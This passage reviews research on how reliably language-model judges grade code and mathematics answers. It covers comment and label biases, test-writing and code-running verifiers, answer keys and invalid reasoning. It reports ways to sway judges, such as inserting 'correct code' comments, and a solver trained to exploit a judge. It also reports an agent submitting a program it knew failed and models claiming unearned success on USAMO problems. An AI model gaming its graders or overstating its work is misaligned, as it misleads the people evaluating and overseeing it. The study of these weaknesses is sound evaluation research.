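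Moon and colleagues measured the size of each effect for older judges. They removed all comments from their programs, then made one of six changes that don't affect what the program does. The table shows the results on Python for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o: right programs passed | GPT-4o: wrong programs failed | Llama: right programs passed | Llama: wrong programs failed |
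|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 49.0% | 83.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 83.5% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% | 50.0% | 81.9% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 24.5% | 93.0% |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 84.9% |
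| An added function that is never used | 77.7% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 82.8% |

Comments describing the wrong task nearly always made judges more likely to fail a program, and changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average across all judges and languages. GPT-4o's largest drop was on correct Java programs, where its true positive rate fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. The words "correct code" made judges more likely to pass a program, and the effect was similarly large, especially on the Llama models. A comment that a beginner wrote the program made judges stricter in 95% of cases, by 5.6 points on average. Praise for an expert author had a weaker and less consistent effect.

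Random variable names made judges more lenient in 80% of cases, with an average change of 4.3 points, even though such names make a program harder for people to read. When Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, one-letter names made it slightly stricter. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and more so as the names got longer. The researchers suggest that the judge may treat long names as a sign of sophistication.

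Adding one unused function to a program changed the models' grading accuracy by 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction. Adding eight made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to pass Python programs, whether or not they were correct. It passed 89.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, but failed only 46.7% of incorrect ones, down from 63.5%.

These changes affected the judges' leniency much more than their ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on Python was 73.9% without comments, 71.6% with "correct code" comments and 71.5% with descriptions of the wrong task. Llama's balanced accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.7% with "correct code" comments, because it had been rejecting about half of all correct programs. Such comments can still distort a ranking if one model regularly adds them and another doesn't. Suppose half of each model's programs are correct.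 GPT-4o would pass about 61% of the programs from the model that adds no comments, and about 71% of those from the model that labels its code correct.

As a remedy, Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases and judge each program by how it would do on them, though the model still couldn't run any code. The average effect of the six changes fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones, mostly because the negative comments swayed the judge less. Adding "Correct code" still raised the share of correct programs passed by 8.1 points. The remedy also lowered the judge's balanced accuracy on the unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

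Deleting all comments before judging is a simpler defense, and some of Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that losing the honest ones would reduce accuracy only slightly. Judges averaged 70.3% accuracy when they saw the full code and 69.3% when they saw the same code without comments. Average accuracy was highest, at 71.4%, when they saw the writer's whole response, including the explanation around the code. Deleting comments would do nothing about variable names or unused functions, however.

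*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of code review with Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, cites an earlier result in which a judge averaged 55.4% accuracy on security patches designed to mislead it.

### Labels in the judge's prompt

Misleading information can also come from the prompt around the code. In many automated systems, the prompt tells the judge which model wrote an answer or that one answer is a revised version of another. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard took the pairs from CodeJudgeBench, left the code unchanged and attached a short description to the answer shown first. The answer shown second usually got an opposite or neutral description. They tested eleven possible biases with these descriptions and a twelfth by changing the order of the answers. The three judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and an OpenAI model that they identify only as GPT.

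For the two Qwen models, the paper tested each note with the right answer first and with the right answer second. The accuracies for the two orders can be used to calculate how often the judge chose the first answer, which should be half the time. For GPT, the paper reports only the trials with the right answer first. The figures below, from April 2026, are for the code-writing task except in the last column.

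| Note on the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first | Qwen3-4B chose the first | GPT chose the first, when right | GPT chose the first, when right (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 58% | 46% | 80% | 77% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% | 55% | 89% | 84% |
| Refined revision | 85% | 56% | 89% | 77% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 50% | 84% | 69% |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 52% | 87% | 83% |
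| Written by a well-known model | 64% | 47% | 83% | 63% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 59% | 47% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% of developers preferred the style | 56% | 43% | 74% | 63% |
| Rich formatting and engaging trivia | 52% | 42% | 76% | 61% |
| Focuses on the final answer | 46% | 47% | 81% | 75% |
| From a minority group | 45% | 43% | 78% | 66% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 29% | 39% | 70% | 62% |

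Qwen2.5-Coder-3B followed the notes most closely. Without a note, it was close to guessing, with an accuracy of about 53% averaged over the two orders. A judge that can barely tell which program is right will follow almost any hint. With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the right program 92.6% of the time when that program came first and 8.4% of the time when it came second. Qwen3-4B was right about 71% of the time without a note, and the notes affected it much less. But its accuracy covers only the 44% of items on which it gave a readable verdict.

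Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard report that notes about reasoning or refinement raised GPT's accuracy, especially on hard pairs. On hard repairs, for example, the note about step-by-step reasoning raised it from 65.8% to 83.8%. But the note always described the right answer favorably. The same pull toward the first answer would have lowered accuracy if that answer had been wrong, as it did for both Qwen models. The experiment therefore shows that GPT responds to such notes, but gives no evidence that they make it a better judge.

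Some notes that sound like praise made an answer less likely to be chosen. All three judges chose an answer less often when a note described it as extended and detailed, although judges of ordinary text often prefer longer answers. A note saying that 90% of developers preferred an answer's style also slightly reduced its chances. GPT was most easily swayed on the test-writing task, where the judge has the least information. A note about formatting and trivia lowered its accuracy there by 16.5 points.

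The notes could also make a judge look more reliable than it was. When Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B the same code-writing pairs twice, it repeated its verdict 59% of the time. Adding the note about a confident tone raised this to 86%, because the model kept choosing the first program.

They recommend neutral prompts and showing each pair in both orders, but they didn't test any remedy. Showing both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position but not the effect of a label that stays with the same program, so it is safer to leave such labels out.

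### Writing tests and running them

A language model can also judge a program by writing unit tests for it and having a computer run them. The model then doesn't have to trace the code itself, and comments and variable names can't change the output. But it still has to work out the correct output, which is difficult. On CodeJudgeBench, judges did worst on average at picking the test with the right output.

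A wrong expected output in a test can make a correct program fail. Suppose a model writes ten tests, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so a correct program that must pass every test has about a 40% chance of failing. Adding tests catches more bugs but also makes a bad test more likely, so requiring programs to pass every generated test works poorly. If programs are scored by how many tests they pass, a bad test only lowers a correct program's score.

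*Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on simple Python problems. The model scored 38.6% at writing code but only 18.6% at writing tests. Step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over several attempts improved the tests considerably, but using the improved tests to choose among several programs still gave worse results than no selection.

*Scoring Verifiers* (2025) turned existing coding benchmarks into sets of programs to score and rank, and compared several methods of scoring and ranking them. Recent reasoning models wrote much better tests than ordinary models, and using more tests made the scores more accurate.

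*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares judges that predict correctness by reading the code with judges that write unit tests. Both struggled on harder problems. Combining the two methods consistently worked better than using either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Tests written one after another, with the earlier ones in view, were more accurate and more varied than tests written independently.

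The unit tests used as ground truth also have limits. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) examines whether the tests in current benchmarks are strong enough, and notes that LiveCodeBench uses language models to generate many of its tests from known correct solutions. The contest sites have more rigorous tests but often keep them private. Since CodeJudgeBench takes its labels from LiveCodeBench, some of its "good" programs may contain bugs that the original contest's tests would have caught.

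### Judges that can run code

More recent systems give the judge tools and let it decide what to run. One, ARBITER, checks a program and looks for a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested it in October on programs for problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. ARBITER raised the accuracy of verdicts from 71.4% to 87.4%, and the success rate for counterexamples from 40.6% to 62.7%. A counterexample is more useful to a programmer than a verdict, and anyone can check it by running the program. With ARBITER's feedback, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 385 points on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, above the gold medal threshold of 361.

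Sun, Chen and colleagues (November 2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, go further and try to keep the model from deciding the verdict. Their system grades the work of *agents*, models that carry out a task by issuing commands and editing files. It uses one language model in six separate roles, controlled by an ordinary program.

Before any check runs, one role reads the agent's record and final answer and rewrites them as a list of claims, noting which claims depend on which. Another role lists what the task requires. For the final result, it sees only the task and a description of the files as they were before the agent started, so it can't adopt the agent's own idea of success, such as "the provided tests pass". A third role looks for gaps in that list that would let an unfinished task pass every check, and for checks so strict that a finished task could fail them.

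The other three roles handle the checks. The first proposes how to do each check, such as by running the program on new inputs or inspecting a file. The second runs the check and saves the result. The third judges whether the result settles the point, and can order another run. A statement in the agent's record isn't enough to settle a requirement about the finished files.

The controlling program then works out the verdict by fixed rules:

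- *Refuted*: conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory requirement fails.
- *Verified*: every requirement holds, on conclusive evidence.
- *Supported*: every requirement holds, but some of the evidence is limited.
- *Partial*: every check that could run succeeded, but at least one couldn't run.
- *Unverified*: anything else, including a check that crashed.

No role can award a pass, and a missing result never counts as a pass. The model's judgment still matters a great deal, because the model decides what to check and whether the evidence is good enough. If it overlooks a requirement, the system can mark a faulty program as verified.

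Sun and colleagues tested the system on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each task had five recorded attempts, which they replayed to recover the finished files, and the system had to pick the best one. They compared it with LLM-as-a-Verifier, which scores attempts by reading the record, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge in both. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. On these, the system that ran checks picked a successful attempt 30 times, and LLM-as-a-Verifier, which only read the record, did so 24 times. Over all 89 tasks, the two systems scored 80 and 74, and a perfect selector would have scored 86. The best published version of LLM-as-a-Verifier, which used a different model, had scored about 78.

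The scoring method may explain part of the six-task gain. A task counts as solved if a successful attempt ranks first, even if it ties with a failed one. A system with five verdicts will produce more ties than one with finely graded scores. Of LLM-as-a-Verifier's 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, but small differences still ranked one attempt first.

The six failures show where the result depends on the model's judgment. In two tasks, the system accepted a failed attempt because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read one sentence of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, in one case because the test environment lacked the image-processing model it needed.

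Running code can also reveal errors in the ground truth. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only stretches. The benchmark gave the agent's program full marks after checking its correctness on just one random matrix of each size. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program returned a wrong vector. Some entries of this matrix were around 10²³ and others below 1, so rounding erased a small but essential difference.

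Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a weakness in the grading. The term may be too strong for a rounding error on such extreme numbers. But the agent submitted the program unchanged after one of its later tests had shown a failure of this kind.

The system can also check an agent's claims while it works and return any counterexample. Sun and colleagues compared the same agent with and without this help on three benchmarks:

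| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without checks | Solved with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics, public sample) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The agent solved 30 tasks only with the checks and nine only without them, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But the checks made the agent take about ten times as long. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the system also sent the agent back to work, up to three times for each final claim, if it tried to stop without a certificate. With that much more time, the agent might have solved some of the extra tasks without a judge. Sun and colleagues leave a comparison with equal computing power for future work.

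Judges that run code and judges that only read it have complementary strengths and do best together, according to the review of earlier work in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*

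## How reliably can a judge check a final answer?

A judge may check a final answer with or without an answer key. With a key, it decides whether the stated answer means the same thing as the key's, which takes careful reading and a little algebra. Without one, as under the V1 mathematics prompt, it must decide from the problem and the solution alone whether the answer is right, which may take as much work as solving the problem.

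### Matching answers by rule

Developers often leave the first task to software with hand-written rules. The software extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a box or a fixed phrase required by the prompt. It then normalizes the answer, for example by removing spaces and rewriting different notations in one standard form. Finally, it compares the result with the key as text, as a number within some tolerance, or symbolically. To compare n(n+1)/2 with n²/2 + n/2 symbolically, algebra software subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero.

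Each step can go wrong. A rule that ignores context or units may fail to match equivalent answers such as 0.5π and 90°, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes" (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). A checker may also reject 12/36 when the key is 1/3 (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*). Algebra software can easily reduce that fraction, but only if the earlier steps output it in a form the software can read.

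Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge final answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and gathered 8,000 solutions by models of different strengths. GPT-4o labeled whether each solution matched the answer key, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93). The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the solutions by one of the stronger models, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers passed were right, but the checkers passed only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset.

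The checkers also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers tend to be more complicated expressions. A benchmark that uses rule-based grading may therefore understate the lead of the best models.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, shows how much a checker's results depend on its settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the answers. Another audit examined 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. That figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with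 the 14% of right answers that the checkers rejected in Huang and colleagues' test.

Rule-based checkers occasionally accept wrong answers too. One of the audited checkers accepts a whole number that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, probably because it allows a small relative error.

### Using a judge to compare answers

Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, argue for replacing symbolic comparison with a judge because symbolic comparison doesn't work well across the many ways of writing an answer. If a response gives "180 minutes" in a sentence and the problem requires hours, a judge can convert the units without a rule written in advance for that case.

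Luong and colleagues prompt their judge, built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, to try to prove that an answer matches the reference before concluding that the two differ. This works against the main weakness of rule-based checkers, their tendency to reject correct answers written in a different form. The prompt also includes examples of equivalent answers, such as √2/2 and 1/√2, or sets that list the same elements in a different order.

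The judge's verdicts matched human grades on 791 of 800 solutions to olympiad problems, or 98.9%. It passed one of the 275 wrong answers and failed eight of the 525 right ones. The paper describes the 98.9% as the accuracy on right answers alone, but that was 98.5%. Errors this rare hardly affect a benchmark score. A model that truly solves 60% of the problems would score about 59.2%.

The test was favorable to the judge in some ways. Luong and colleagues had reworded many problems to make the answers easy to compare. One problem originally required a list of 2,025 whole numbers, and they changed it to require only the sum, 4,151,879,777. They also specified degrees in questions about angles. Only two models wrote the 800 solutions, and one of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

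Even so, the result shows how much an answer key helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 68.2% of the benchmark's problems, but its judgments were almost always correct when it had the key, so it must have correctly graded many answers to problems it could not reliably solve.

### Why published error rates differ so much

Other judges appear far less reliable. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject too many right ones. Their main example comes from Cai and colleagues, who compared the two methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker had lower error rates of both kinds. It passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, while the judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones.

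It would be a mistake to conclude that judges in general pass a third of wrong answers. The survey doesn't say which model produced that figure, and the choice of model and of test answers can change an error rate enormously:

| Checker | Answers in the test | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, in Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Judge, in Cai and colleagues | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
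| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Luong and colleagues | Reworded olympiad problems | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B, in Huang and colleagues | Only answers that a rule had not passed | about 3% | 41% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, in Gupta and Joshi | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The DeepSeek model rejected 41% of the right answers it was given, but Huang and colleagues deliberately gave it only the answers that a rule had not passed. The rule had already passed all the right answers in familiar formats, so the remaining right answers were harder to match. Judging by the precision of random guesses, only about 17% of the remaining answers were right. The model passed 59% of the right ones, and 79% of its passes were right, so it passed roughly 3% of the wrong answers.

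The last row shows that judges don't always lean toward accepting answers. AceMath-7B-RM rejected almost two-fifths of correct answers. Its low false positive rate may be partly due to the test, since artificially corrupted answers can be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Gupta and Joshi also report that, when the judge has a key, general-purpose models lose about 20 percentage points of overall accuracy when they move to hard items, while the best systems lose about 8. These drops aren't comparable with the 33.6%, which counts only wrong answers. They do suggest that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy on unusual ones, which are the main reason for using a judge.

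Rules rarely pass wrong answers, and judges can recover right answers that rules reject, so Huang and colleagues combined them. The judge checks only the answers that the rule rejects. This raised the share of right answers passed by about three percentage points over the rule alone, and more than 98% of the answers passed were still right. The arrangement helps small judges because they sometimes reason too much about easy cases and reject an obvious match.

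The combination also gave better rewards for training. A 7-billion-parameter solver averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when a rule alone supplied the rewards. Training took about a quarter longer.

However, more accurate judges didn't always give better rewards. Huang and colleagues trained their small judge further on comparing answers, which improved its precision and recall on the fixed test set. But the solver trained with this judge reached only 55.6%, because it learned to write responses that the judge wrongly passed. Some judges even pass responses with no mathematical content. A test on ordinary solutions doesn't reveal these weaknesses, because ordinary solvers aren't trained to get past the judge.

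### When the key is wrong

A judge with a key should only compare the answer with that key, but some judges also rely on prior knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on factual questions after replacing the right key with a wrong one. Each judge saw one answer that matched the original key and one that matched the replacement. The judges were instructed to grade by the key provided, so the correct response was to pass the answer that matched the replacement and fail the other.

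On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the right key to 49.8% with a random wrong key of the same type. A judge that failed every answer would have scored 50%. Across the judges, the main error was failing answers that matched the wrong key. GPT-4o apparently passed only answers that agreed with both the key and its own knowledge, which was impossible when the two conflicted. When the replacement key agreed with a judge's prior beliefs, accuracy barely fell.

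More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt didn't solve the problem. The researchers call it a fundamental limitation, but their results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on any of the four question sets. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model lost 49.3 points on SciQ without its reasoning mode and 13.8 with it.

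A judge can recall the answers to these factual questions at once, but in mathematics it usually has to work the answer out, so it may have a firm belief less often. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to mathematics, mostly calculations and concepts from finance. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, five judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with experts when given no reference solution, and 0.21 when given a slightly altered, wrong one. Most of the judges' errors with the wrong reference were plain mistakes, such as claiming that it agreed with an answer when it didn't. In a few cases, though, a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

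When scoring a benchmark, it is probably better for the judge to follow the answer key even where the key is wrong, although overruling it would give the right verdict on that answer. The key's errors then affect every model in the same way, and correcting the key fixes all the scores. A judge that follows the key only sometimes makes these errors harder to find. They are common enough to matter, even in published benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the reference solutions GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent.

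### Judging without a key

A judge without an answer key can sometimes check an answer more easily than it could find one. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, give the example of a man who sells three-fifths of his land and has 12.8 hectares left. One model's answer for the original area is 20.8 hectares and another's is 32. The judge can check 32 by subtracting three-fifths of it (19.2), which leaves the required 12.8.

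Many competition problems have no such shortcut. If a problem asks for the smallest whole number with some property, the judge can perhaps confirm that the answer has the property, but it must solve most of the problem to confirm that no smaller number does.

A simple strategy for a judge is to solve the problem independently and pass an answer only if it matches its own. The true positive rate is then the judge's own chance of solving the problem. If it solves half of the problems at some level of difficulty, it rejects about half of the right answers there, so it would be strict on hard problems. It passes a wrong answer only when its own mistake leads to the same result, so false positives would be rare unless the solver and the judge tend to make the same mistakes.

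Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a model's ability to judge an answer depends on its ability to solve the question. They combined 160 questions by finance professionals with the 40 from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and three people graded each response. Five of the models then acted as judges. The researchers split each judge's results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The table gives the kappa between the judge and the expert graders for pointwise scoring.

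| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, own reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed better with the experts on questions that it could answer than on those it couldn't, although the difference was small for Yi. The comparison between the first two columns isn't entirely fair, because questions that a judge can't answer are probably hard for other models too, and kappa changes with the share of right answers. But the last column uses the same questions as the second, and a correct reference raised every judge's kappa on them to at least 0.56. The judges could evidently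 read and compare solutions to these questions but lacked the correct answer.

A reference that the judge wrote itself was a poor substitute. In pairwise scoring, it raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions the model could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. Zheng and colleagues had found that it helped to have GPT-4 write its own solution before judging, but this remedy is limited because a wrong solution can make the grading worse. Correct solutions by GPT-4o did work nearly as well as human ones once people had checked them.

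### Strong solvers and weak judges

Stephan and colleagues found a similar link with older models on three sets of mathematics problems. Each judge saw two solutions and had to say whether both, one or neither was right. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was correct 90% of the time on grade-school problems, 74% on multiple-choice algebra and 61% on competition problems. The leading judges recognized more than 95% of cases where both answers were right, and had the most trouble when both were wrong.

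The accuracy of the judge and of the two solvers at solving the problems explained at least 85% of the variation in how well the four largest judges did. This is partly because two strong solvers are often both right, which is the easiest case to judge. The results for pairs with exactly one right answer are more informative. In those pairs, judges often identified the right answer less than 20% of the time when it came from the weaker solver. They tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because stronger models write more convincingly. The researchers could predict 70–75% of the judges' decisions from simple features of the writing, such as patterns in the types of words.

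These judges seem to have relied partly on how a good solution usually looks. If they had solved each problem independently, their errors would have depended on the problem and not on the style of the solution.

*Variation in Verification* (2026), as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, tested judges without an answer key and separated the effect of problem difficulty from that of solver strength. Judges rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. We would expect this if judges solve the problem themselves and reject any answer that doesn't match theirs. As the solver got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. A strong solver's remaining mistakes are probably the hardest to spot, as with the programs in CodeJudgeBench.

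Stephan and colleagues found that judges could reliably tell which of two models was better on average, but could not reliably pick the right answer to a single problem. For the older models, it worked better to use the same computing power to have the judge solve the problem as well, then take the most common of the three answers.

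## How often does wrong reasoning reach the right answer?

A judge that checks only the final answer also passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. To measure how often this happens, researchers use *conditional validity*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose reasoning is also valid.

Let v be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and g the share of the other attempts that land on the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always leads to the right answer, then

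conditional validity = v / (v + (1 − v)g)

Suppose that 40% of attempts use valid reasoning and 20% of the rest reach the right answer by luck. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are valid and 12 are lucky, so 40 of the 52 right answers, or 77%, come from valid reasoning. Now suppose that the problems are harder, with 5% of attempts valid and 15% of the rest lucky. Then 19.25% of attempts reach the right answer, and only 26% of those use valid reasoning. This share is lower, even though invalid attempts succeed less often, because valid attempts are much rarer.

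Precision is calculated the same way when only the final answer is checked. The check is equivalent to a judge with a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 1 − g, where g is the share of solutions with wrong reasoning that reach the right answer.

Someone has to read a model's solutions to determine its conditional validity, because models with the same final-answer score can differ in it. A model that reasons validly in 10% of its attempts and reaches the right answer by luck in 47% of the others would score 52%, the same as the model in the first example, but its conditional validity would be 19%.

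### Routes to a right answer without a valid argument

Some problems have answers that a solver can guess from small cases. One problem at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to find every positive integer k for which the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0) to C(n,n), divided by n + 1, is a whole number for every n. For n = 2 the expression is (2ᵏ + 2)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. Trying k = 2 and k = 4 with a few more values of n gives a whole number each time, so the obvious guess is every even k. The guess is right, but most of the work is proving that every even k works for every n. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave this problem to eleven models, and none averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

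A solver can also test a few candidates and stop at the first that works. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding every function f with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, checks that it satisfies the equation and presents it as the solution without ruling out other functions. The o3 model did much the same when it tried only straight lines in the functional equation described earlier.

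Working back from the answer is common in chemistry. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to identify a salt containing 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate and checked that the percentage matched, but it never did the same calculation for two rival salts, which would have been excluded because they contain 87% and 77% thallium.

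Finally, errors can cancel or turn out not to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution in which a model introduced the same wrong factor, equal to either 1 or −1, in two places. The two factors multiplied to 1, so the result was unaffected. Another question asked how many values in the spectrum of a physical system lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

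### Olympiad problems and the models of early 2025

Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training, grade solutions to problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. The shortlist is the pool from which each year's olympiad problems come. A solution counted as correct if it dealt with every part of the problem and contained no significant error. For problems with a definite final answer, they compared the two standards:

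| Model | Right final answer | Fully correct, among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

DeepSeek R1 had the most right answers, but none of them had a valid solution. These percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as one valid solution among eight right answers for o1 and two among 14 for o3-mini, so the differences between the models may mean little. Together, though, the results clearly show that almost all the right answers lacked a valid solution.

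In the formula, g was between 28% and 63%, which is very high. One reason is that many of these problems have simple answers that a solver can find by trying the obvious candidates. The evaluators found that proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems with a final answer than on those that asked only for a proof. The models may also have reproduced some answers from their training data, since the shortlists and their solutions are on the internet.

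Petrov and colleagues avoided that risk by testing models on the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. They added several newer models later. Each model tried the six problems four times, and two experts marked every solution out of 7. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

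The USAMO requires proofs, but it is also a much harder contest than the AIME, where only the final answer counts. Comparing these scores with the same models' excellent AIME results, as is often done, therefore exaggerates how much requiring a proof lowers scores. The scores also do not measure conditional validity, because four of the six problems state the conclusion and ask only for a proof, leaving no final answer to reach by luck.

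*The Open Proof Corpus* made a cleaner comparison by asking for proofs on the answer contests themselves. It used 112 problems from AIME, HMMT and two similar contests held in 2025. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer, and people with olympiad experience marked the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores. Requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, so roughly nine in ten of Gemini's right answers had a valid proof, compared with about seven in ten of o3's. (The paper also says that 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, which fits the other figures only as a share of all the problems.)

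The true shares may be slightly lower, because the markers sometimes overlooked errors, but they are still far above those in *Brains vs. Bytes*. Although the two studies were only months apart, the models here were stronger and the problems easier, and both differences raise v.

### Errors that don't undermine the answer

A false statement in a solution doesn't necessarily make the argument fail. In September 2026, Yeadon and colleagues distinguished false statements from failed arguments in solutions by three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They started with the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and kept those that needed several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. After removing ill-posed questions and questions with more than one defensible answer, they had 79. Each model answered every question in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions.

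Each solution received two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first false step, if any. A false claim counted as a false step even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Trying an approach and abandoning it didn't count, unless the attempt included a false claim. Leaving out a derivation didn't count either, as long as the claim was plausible and not demonstrably false.

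By these rules, 83 solutions had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and no false step, and 24 had a right answer with a false step. The researchers then sorted the 24 by the role of the error:

- In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch, or the model corrected it before the conclusion. One model said that a certain matrix had rank 1 and calculated the correct rank several steps later.
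- In seven, it was in a side remark. One model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for the amplitude.
- In seven, it was a numerical or algebraic mistake that left the requested answer unchanged.
- In two, the argument for the answer failed.

One of these two was the question about values below 14. Part of the other was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. The model's answer, that it goes down, was correct, but the reason it gave was that the amplitude decreases, and amplitude is a different quantity from frequency. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

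Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 130 (84%) were valid if any false step counts as invalidating a solution, and 152 (99%) were valid if only a failure of the supporting argument counts. Two failures are too few to give a precise rate, but they suggest that these models rarely reached a right answer through an argument that failed.

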